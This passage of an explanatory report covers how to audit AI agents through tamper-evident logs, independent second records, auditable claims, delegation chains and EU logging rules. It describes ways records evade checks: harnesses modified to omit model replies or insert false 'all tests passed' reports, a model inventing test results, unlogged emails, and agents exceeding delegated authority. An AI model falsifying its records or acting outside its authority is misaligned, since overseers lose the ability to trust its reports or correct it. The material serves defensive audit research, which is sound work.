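where pₖ is the probability that message k correctly fulfils the intention. With two equally likely readings of "deliver", H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If a clarifying question makes one reading 95% likely, H falls to about 0.20.

A low value means that little doubt remains in the estimates, but they may still be wrong. If language models supply the probabilities, both agents can be confident and wrong, or each can be confident of a different reading. The protocol discards the temporary interface once the task is complete, so an auditor can recover the agreed meaning only from a saved record of the negotiation. The proposal includes no empirical evaluation, and it recommends fixed contracts where stability matters more than flexibility.

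Companies could combine the two approaches by letting agents negotiate in ordinary language and requiring them to put the result into a structured message before anyone ships goods or pays. The auditor would still have to interpret any free text, but the price, quantity, deadline and authority would be in fields with published definitions. The seller's signed cart in the payments protocol already comes close to this.

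No vocabulary helps with an agent that doesn't use the protocol. The hospital's agent might order through a website with Reyes's saved password, leaving the supplier with neither a token nor a mandate. The drone might cross the zone without asking. Companies can prevent the first problem on their own systems. If the supplier's ordering system refuses every order without a valid token, the protocol becomes the only way to order, and the supplier has complete mediation for that system even though nobody monitors the agent as a whole. The supplier must also stop accepting saved passwords, including those that human customers still use. The hospital can't close its airspace in the same way, so it needs a sensor that detects drones. An auditor can then look for flights that match no contract.

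## Making records that an outsider can check

The hospital's drone sensor is useful to an auditor because the delivery company doesn't control it. For most agents, the only record is a log that the harness writes and the company keeps. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but not that the log was accurate when written.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside timestamps

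A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and a good function makes it impractical to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, uses a standard function called SHA-256:

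fingerprint = SHA-256(previous fingerprint, sequence number, content)

For the email agent, a log with three entries could look like this, with invented fingerprints of four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the record of customer 4417 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Sent an email to j.ortiz@example.net | 7c1e | b40d |
| 3 | Told the employee that the email had gone out | b40d | 29fa |

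Suppose an employee changes the address in entry 2. The new content no longer produces the fingerprint b40d, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a break there. If the employee also replaces b40d with the new fingerprint, entry 3 still contains the old one. But someone who can write to the whole table can also recompute entry 3, making the chain consistent again.

The last entry is easier to attack because nothing follows it. Deleting entry 3 leaves a valid log with two entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The chain alone revealed them at nine positions but not at the end of the log.

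Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The signer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key can't produce new signatures for the recomputed entries. However, whoever runs the harness usually holds its key, so the company could rewrite the log and sign it again. Deleting entry 3 would also still go undetected, because the two remaining entries are properly signed.

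To get an outside timestamp, the company sends the latest fingerprint, 29fa, to a party it doesn't control. That party signs the fingerprint together with the time, without needing to read the log. If anyone later changes or deletes any of the three entries, the log will no longer match 29fa. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log that the operator controls lacks this advantage, because an outsider still has to trust the operator.

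A dishonest company could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. Each version would be internally consistent, and an ordinary timestamping service would sign both. A company can rule this out by publishing the log's fingerprints where everyone sees the same sequence. In ten tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking against published fingerprints exposed the second version every time, while no check exposed it without them.

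| What someone does | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain and outside timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 2 only | Found | Found | Found |
| Changes entry 2 and recomputes the rest | Missed | Found, unless they hold the key | Found |
| Deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Shows two auditors different logs | Missed, unless the auditors compare | Missed, unless the auditors compare | Found, if the fingerprints are public |
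| Sends an email without logging it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Logs something that never happened | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The timestamp protects only the entries that came before it, so a company has to add new timestamps often. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the fingerprints of 100 events into one with a Merkle tree, which joins fingerprints in pairs, then joins the results in pairs, until one remains. They publish that last fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. To prove that one event belongs to the batch, the company discloses that event and about seven fingerprints, and the other 99 events stay private.

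Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. If the agent produces one event a second, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished entries. A blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

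These techniques can also work with privacy rules. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, each event has its own encryption key, so a company can show an auditor only the disputed events. *aiAuthZ* can erase old personal data without breaking its chain, because the chain covers only fingerprints of the data, but the auditor can't see the erased data either. An auditor can use a published fingerprint to check a log, but not to recover one the company has lost.

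### A valid log can be incomplete or false

Cryptography on the log can't solve the problems in the last two rows of the table. If the harness sends two emails and logs only one, the log is still consistent, and its signature and timestamp are still genuine. The log has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, but it lacks completeness, meaning that there is an entry for everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and add that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

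In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor can't tell from the signed log which of these happened, and without the gateway's record wouldn't know there was a fourth email. They also prove that, under stated assumptions, some claims about agents cannot be supported without such an independent record.

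Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on a real harness, the coding tool aider. They added a hash chain to aider's own record, then modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In 14 others it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

### What existing frameworks keep

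Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, and one of these also computed a checksum for its log. The other thirteen had no such log. On a separate scale for session records, fourteen frameworks got the lowest score, which means they keep no lasting record or they rewrite or delete it in normal use.

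A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but not these. The audit covers only public code, so it leaves out Anthropic's Claude Code and whatever companies have built around their own agents. Even so, a company that uses one of these frameworks unmodified could meet a legal duty to keep logs and still have no records that an outsider can verify.

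Nian and colleagues offer weaker evidence about the security of open-source agents. Agent Audit, a program from their own research group, scanned the code of six projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

These findings are about security and give little direct evidence about records. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible if the log is on the same machine, because an attacker who gains control through a tool may be able to change the log. But the number of such faults in a project doesn't show whether it keeps a log or sends that log to an outside party.

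The count is also uncertain. The program placed only 134 of its 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scan is proxy evidence and that independent researchers should repeat it with other tools.

### A harness that dropped tool calls

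A record can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. In one of Dai and colleagues' runs, the model sent three calls in one reply. The harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, which the model then sent. The saved record contains only that last call and its result, with no sign that an earlier reply was rejected.

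In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. The harness had rejected 21 because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because they contained an unsupported argument. The researchers could not explain the other two.

The refused calls never ran, so they did no damage. But if one of them had been an attempt to read a forbidden file, someone reading the record would think the agent had never tried.

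Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an independent log. They found 33 with missing or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell the misleading records from the sound ones.

### What readers can tell from a record alone

To test whether a careful reader might still notice when something is wrong with a record, Dai and colleagues ran fourteen coding tasks twice in each of five harnesses, all using Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

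Three models then served as examiners. Each received the record of one run, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. The examiners had to identify what the agent had done, what fault it had been dealing with, and whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote the passages they relied on and label each with the kind of evidence it was. A program then identified who had written each quoted passage.

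| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault correctly | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Share of quotations the examiner considered corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Share that the program found to be corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Altered records that the examiner called altered | 49% | 85% | 49% |
| Unaltered records that the examiner called altered | 5% | 42% | 20% |

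The records were clearly useful. With only the final code to go on, no examiner named the fault in more than 17% of runs.

The examiners were much worse at judging their own evidence. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. In one record, for instance, a tool's report that a test file was unchanged counted, but the agent's later statement that all checks had passed did not. This standard is lenient, since the harness could have falsified the tool's report too, yet the examiners still overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

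Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on runs driven by GPT-5.5, and it did so by 30 points.

To test whether readers can detect alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined the method until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so the results apply to careful tampering, not clumsy edits. Claude Sonnet 5 performed best, detecting about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini detected more, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered, which makes its flags hard to use. A majority vote of human annotators detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine records.

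Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The researchers showed two of the examiners the aider records with a missing reply and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 incomplete records, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented paragraph about passing tests was easier to detect, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records that contained it. But when the researchers had asked it only what happened in those runs, it had quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

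Stronger models will probably notice more contradictions, but they can't do much about an entry that someone has removed cleanly, because the remaining text contains no contradiction.

### How a second writer works

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer, a party other than the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. A harness can write whatever it likes in its own log, but it still has to call the model and act on its surroundings. The second writer records what passes at these two points:

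1. A proxy, a program that relays messages, sits between the harness and the model. It stores every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
2. Other software logs every process that starts and every file that changes on the machine where the agent works.
3. Both streams go into a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.
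4. A small program also copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, which exposes any later edits.
5. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units and compares them with the ledger. A unit is a piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool.

The comparison runs in both directions. A unit in the ledger with no match in the harness's record is an omission. A unit in the harness's record with no match in the ledger is either an invention or a changed version of something real. Applied to the email agent, the result could look like this:

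| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for customer record 4417 | The model asks for customer record 4417 | Match |
| The model asks to email the whole record to a stranger | No entry | Omission |
| The model asks to email a summary to the customer | The model asks to email a summary to the customer | Match |
| No entry | The model notes that the customer confirmed the address | Invention |

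Each type of record needs its own rule for splitting it into units, and each rule took 15 to 26 lines of code. A record type may also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as an error message passed to the model. The exemptions depend on a unit's position in the record, not its wording, which an attacker could copy.

A program makes the comparison because readers made little use of the ledger. When Dai and colleagues gave examiners the ledger along with the record, they named the fault about as often as without it. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped examiners find alterations.

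The ledger needs both streams because each covers events that the other misses. For example, SWE-agent's refused tool calls appear only in the traffic with the model, because they never ran and so started no process and changed no file.

The opposite problem arises when a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change a failing test's output to a passing one before the model received it. The false result then passed through the proxy and entered the ledger as a genuine message. But the operating system had also logged the test program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. Comparing this code with the reported result revealed the falsehood in all 11 runs that had a failing test to misreport, and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

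The ledger shows that the model wrote a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true. If the model invents a successful test, the two accounts still match, so an auditor has to look for the test in the process log.

### How well the comparison worked

The fairest test resembles a real audit, in which the auditor gets one unfamiliar record and can't adjust the rules to fit it. Dai and colleagues fixed their rules and then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, a model they had not used before. They made 66 altered copies of the resulting records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing entries in 15 of those 84, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them.

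An earlier test used runs driven by DeepSeek and covered records in five formats.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

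Most of the 37 false alarms had the same cause. When a run ends, the harness saves the last tool's output but doesn't send it back to the model. The genuine output therefore never passes through the proxy, and the comparison treated it as invented. The researchers had already exempted this case in one record format, and later extended the exemption to two more. Only one false alarm remained, but this is not a fair estimate of the false alarm rate because they made the change after reading these records. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the exemptions were already final.

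The last row of the table also needs a qualification. The scoring program for one of these two harnesses at first found only three of eight omissions because it misread the harness's exported database. It found all eight after the researchers fixed the error.

A check with so many exemptions that it never reports anything would also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the program flagged all 199.

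The exemption for the last tool output can let important alterations go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" there, and the final test result is often what an auditor most wants to know. The exit code would have revealed the change, so a company should check exit codes as well as messages.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and had it try to get false entries past the comparison. This exposed one weakness, which they then repaired.

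The second writer adds fairly little overhead. In principle, the ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. In practice, it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system saves each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

### What the second writer depends on

The results depend on two assumptions, one of which is that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues enforced this by letting the harness connect to the network only through the proxy, and no run made an outside connection. A company whose agents browse the web or call outside services would have to route that traffic through a logging point as well.

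The other assumption is that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If a company runs both the harness and the ledger, it could rewrite both sets of records before anyone timestamps them. The records would still be useful for finding faults like SWE-agent's, but they would be weak evidence in a customer's dispute with the company.

The model's developer may keep its own copy of each call, which an outsider can compare with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the developer's copies of all 708 calls from the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the developer returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no such outside copy. The developer's copies also cover only what the harness and the model send each other, so they would not have exposed the harness that misreported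 a failing test to the model.

All the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes on a machine the researchers controlled. An agent that sends emails or pays invoices mostly affects systems outside its own machine, so the mail gateway or the bank is better placed to keep the second record of those actions.

Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a system that keeps its own record of each class of consequential action, and comparing that record with the agent's log routinely, not just after a complaint. They would also limit what the system stores to the fields the audit needs. A mail gateway might keep an email's recipient, time and attachment fingerprint, but not its text. This reduces the private data in the company's records, but an auditor could confirm that an email went out and not what it disclosed.

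The gateway also has to identify the sender precisely. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the fourth email came from a shared account, so the gateway's log couldn't show whether the agent or a person had sent it. Recording which program connected to the gateway would help distinguish them. A company can do this by giving each agent its own credentials, as the identity standards for agents already propose.

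## Reaching a verdict from the records

Suppose a firm tells its customers that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Even with signed logs and an independent record from the mail gateway, an auditor can't check this statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify which emails it covers, what period it applies to, or what counts as approval.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable if whoever makes it specifies four things before anyone looks for a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one, and a decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "our agent is safe" includes none of the four. The approach comes from professional assurance, where auditors ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is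 available.

In their constructed example, a firm's agent summarises documents in a folder and emails them. The firm's statement becomes this claim:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the file's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
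| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway, which every external email must pass) |
| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

- The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish that at least one covered email broke the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
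- It is **supported** if there is evidence that the records captured every covered email, and every one of them complied.
- Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the missing record.

The auditable claim is narrower than the original statement. It lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient, and it leaves out emails without attachments. A customer whose private details appeared in the text of such an email might have relied on the original statement.

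### Five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues take this claim through five states, A to E, each with different evidence.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. This shows what the agent could have done in March, but not what it did, so the claim is undecidable.

State B adds three records of one email the agent sent on 4 March. At 10:02:11, the authorization server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for the email's recipient and file. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and named the same grant. A second later, the gateway logged the delivery and computed a matching fingerprint for the file. This email complied, but the claim about March remains undecidable until the auditor has matched every other email from that month.

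State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March, which the gateway delivered. The agent's log contains a click on "confirm" under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none for this email, so the claim is contradicted.

In state D, the agent's log shows no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link that email to other systems' records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. An auditor therefore can't decide whether this email complied. If no other email is in doubt, the claim is undecidable too.

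In state E, the signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. The server has no grant for the fourth, but people also use the agent's account, and the claim doesn't cover emails they send. The verdict is again undecidable until another record shows who sent the fourth email.

The firm's emails in states B to E are all from the same March, so the email to the press is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. Without that email, the claim would be undecidable.

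### Clicks, grants and lost logs

In state C, the agent's own interface wrote the record of the click. A faulty or deceptive harness could log a click that nobody made, or show the user one recipient and send the email to another. The authorization server is outside the agent's control, and under P-7 its grant has to name the recipient and the file. An AIMS draft from the IETF (2026) forbids agents from treating a click in their own interface as sufficient authorization. The agent should instead turn the click into a request to the authorization server, which could send the user a notification in a separate app.

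Even a grant doesn't show that Alvarez read the document before approving it. People who must approve every email separately may stop reading the requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept a single approval for a batch, as long as the grant lists what the batch contains.

The missing grant means different things in states C and D. In state C, the server's log was complete, so a grant would have appeared in it. In state D, the grant may have been in the part the firm lost, so reporting a violation of P-7 there would treat a gap in the records as a fact about the email. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

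This rule could benefit a careless company, since losing a log can prevent a verdict of "contradicted". The paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer could use the contract to require the company to keep its logs, so that losing one would itself be a breach.

### How one missing field affects many policies

A lost log affects only the period it covered, but a field left out of the log's design is missing from every entry. Nian and colleagues prove that every structural policy requiring that field is then undecidable. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only if the log supplies every required field.

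The minimum audit record in the AIMS draft includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that it omits the arguments of the call. An auditor could use such a log to check which agents used the email tool and when, but not to check any rule about who may receive an email, which file it may contain or how much an agent may pay. If 12 of a company's 20 policies depend on arguments, an auditor can check at most the other 8 from the log, however many calls it records.

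The result can be too pessimistic for rules with several parts, because the known parts are sometimes enough to reach a verdict. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a way to apply this idea to health records. Its program treats each condition as true, false or unknown, resolves what it can from the log, and returns a shorter policy containing only the unresolved parts. When new information arrives, the program checks those parts.

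Suppose a hospital may send a message containing a patient's data only if the patient has consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. If the log contains the patient's consent, the message complied, even if its purpose is unknown. If a complete log of consents contains none from the patient and the recipient is the patient's doctor, a person has to decide whether the purpose counts as treatment.

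Garg and colleagues estimated how much of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a program could check this way. Of the law's 84 clauses on transmitting data, a program could decide every condition in 17, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some of the conditions it could not decide concern beliefs, such as whether the hospital thought a death was suspicious.

### The same-records argument

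Zhao and colleagues also prove that some evidence can never support a claim, however carefully an auditor reads it. Their model makes four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records.
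- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose the agent sent emails a and b in March, both with valid grants, and may also have sent email c without a grant and left it out of its log. The log is the same either way, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

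Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument. The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. If the agent could have sent another forbidden email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". In the example, the gateway's log provides coverage because every external email must pass through the gateway.

An independent record must also link the approval to the action's arguments. Suppose the server recorded only that Alvarez had approved "an email". If Alvarez had approved sending the file to the firm's lawyer and the agent had sent it to the press, the server's record would be the same as if Alvarez had approved the press address.

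The last condition is completeness, which signatures and hash chains can't supply, because they are valid in both histories.

The assumptions favour the company, but relaxing them would not make its claim easier to support. If the agent could also invent entries, for example, more histories would be consistent with the records, and "supported" would have to be correct in all of them. The verdict "contradicted" depends more on the assumptions. In state C, it would be wrong if the authorization server had failed to log a grant.

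Independence is also a matter of degree. The teams that run the gateway and the server are separate from the agent's operators but work for the same firm. That separation may satisfy the firm's managers but not a customer in a dispute with the firm. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence on three scales, principal, substrate and evidence, and publishing the grades with the auditor's opinion. For example, if an AI auditor and the agent run on the same substrate, their agreement counts as a single opinion.

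### Why one exception is enough

Suppose the gateway shows that the agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March. To contradict the claim, an auditor needs only one of those emails with no matching grant in a complete grant log. To support the claim, the auditor must match all 400 to grants and have evidence that no email left by another route.

Checking a sample of the emails wouldn't be enough. If one of the 400 has no grant, a random sample of 40 will miss it nine times out of ten. This is less of a problem than in an audit done by hand, because a program can check all 400. The verdict is the same whether one email lacks a grant or 200 do, so the auditor should also report how many do. Zhao and colleagues leave aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter).

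The method has also not been tested on deployed agents, so it is still unknown how often a company's real records would allow any verdict other than "undecidable". The March records were made up for teaching, without running an agent. In a proposed test, researchers would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. They would count correct verdicts and false accusations and time each check.

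### Responsibility along a chain of agents

The March case has only one agent, and Zhao and colleagues leave delegation to future work. Suppose instead that Alvarez asks agent A to send a summary to the firm's lawyer, A passes the job to agent B, and B calls the email tool. The gateway may correctly identify B even though no record links B's call to Alvarez's request.

Such gaps seem to be common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

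Nian and colleagues measure such gaps by following the chain back from the component that acted. Here the full chain runs from B through A to Alvarez. Suppose the log covers four actions with this chain, and an auditor can trace two of them to Alvarez but the other two only to B. The auditor has recovered the complete chain for half of the actions, and the average recovered length is (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.

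OAuth access tokens work well when a person delegates to one agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), however, no protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised a specific action by the third or fourth agent in a chain. A token can list the earlier agents, but the list alone doesn't show what each one allowed the next to do.

*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, would have every log entry record this information. For the email to the lawyer, the entry might contain:

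| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain | Alvarez, agent A, agent B |
| Planner | Agent A, which decided to send the email |
| Executor | Agent B, which called the tool |
| Tool | `send_email` |
| Authority | May email the firm's lawyer |
| Rules checked | P-7, version 3: complied |

An agent in a delegation chain may do only what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. Suppose Alvarez may email anyone, A may email clients and the lawyer, and B may email the lawyer and the press. When B works for A on Alvarez's behalf, it may email only the lawyer. If B emails the press, the auditor can see that it exceeded its authority in this chain, although it could have sent the same email on another task. Recording the planner separately also helps the auditor distinguish a bad decision by A from a mistake by B.

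If B writes this entry, the auditor is again relying on an audited party. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that every participant keep its own records. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agents record actions and delegations, and the tool or service records each request as it arrives. A shared identifier travels with the task so that an auditor can connect the records. If B drops the identifier, the auditor can't use it to connect later records to earlier ones, but the service can still record that a request arrived without one.

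A person can't reasonably be expected to check every agent in a long chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", which are points set by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Software can't pay damages, so in practice the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. The customer would then know whom to hold responsible, even before an auditor finds the faulty component.

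### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the text that a group of agents produced, because somebody copied it into a report or an email and the logs are no longer available. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed implicit execution tracing for this situation. It hides a mark in the text that identifies which agent wrote each part:

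1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among many candidates according to their probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts these probabilities in its own pattern.
2. An auditor with a registry of the keys calculates how well each agent's pattern fits every stretch of 64 tokens.
3. Where the best-fitting agent changes, a program marks a boundary. It then assigns each segment to an agent.

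With four to six agents, the method identified the right author for 82% to 87% of tokens. Language models that tried to divide up the text without using the marks got less than a third right. The marks had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and mathematics problems.

Knowing who wrote each passage doesn't show which agent caused a failure, so the researchers tested that separately. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read records of failed runs from the Who&When benchmark and had to name the agent responsible for each failure. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the records, and repeated the test without the agents' names.

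| How the model read the record | Correct with names, no marks | Correct without names, no marks | Correct without names, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The scores near zero are unsurprising, because without names or marks the model can barely tell the agents apart. The marks recovered about half of the lost ability, but the model still failed to name the right agent more than three-quarters of the time. They helped even less with finding the decisive mistake. With names removed, the model found the right step in 3% to 10% of cases without marks and 4% to 15% with them. A stronger model would probably do better, but the results with names intact show that the task is difficult even with good records.

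The method also needs cooperation in advance, since every agent has to apply its key while writing. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token-level accuracy by about five points. The experiments did not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks, and a forged mark could lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent. Marked text cannot replace the missing fields in a log either. An auditor might learn that agent B wrote an email, but not whether anyone had approved it.

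### The Auditability Card

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions for developers to answer about their systems. Its first five questions correspond to the five conditions for a verdict, and the sixth asks what happens when the records fail. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, their group's firewall for tool calls:

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
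|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with full arguments, output, time and decision |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked and pending calls, and approvals, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can a program check? | Structural rules that the company configures, with the decision stored beside each call |
| Which chain of responsibility is available? | The component that acted and its session, but only part of the earlier delegation |
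| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery, so the auditor depends on outside evidence |

Zhao and colleagues use the answers to fill in the worksheet for an auditable claim. They suggest publishing the card beside the claim so that a customer could see that Aegis records approvals but would not be enough on its own to trace an action through several agents.

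Developers write the answers themselves, so a complete card may still be uninformative or false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes a similar problem with its own format for recording decisions. An automatic check rejected every test record that lacked a required field, but accepted one whose fields for the claim, rule, scope, limits and way to challenge the decision were all blank. Brandes also notes that a false record can pass every such check. A buyer should therefore test the answers, for example by choosing an old run, withholding one of its logs and asking the developer to reach a verdict from the rest.

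## What laws, standards and access give auditors today

A customer's contract can require a company to keep records, but a stranger who receives a misdirected email from the company's agent has no contract and depends on the records the law requires. In the European Union, the AI Act will require logs from some agents starting in December 2027.

### Which agents the EU's logging rules cover

The EU AI Act has no separate class for agents. The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently. In a report on that guidance, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the law firm ECIJA writes that the Act still covers agents in full, because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface and so can meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

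The logging duty applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first applies under product law, when the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one and the product needs an outside assessment. Few office agents will qualify this way, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems meant only for purposes such as automation or convenience.

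The second way an agent can be classified as high-risk is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may bring few legal duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. If a company connects the first agent to its hiring records and uses it to rank applicants, the agent's classification can change.

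An agent sold only for customer correspondence would probably not count as high-risk under either route, but many agents are sold for almost any task. Under the draft guidelines, a system marketed that broadly is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking applicants.

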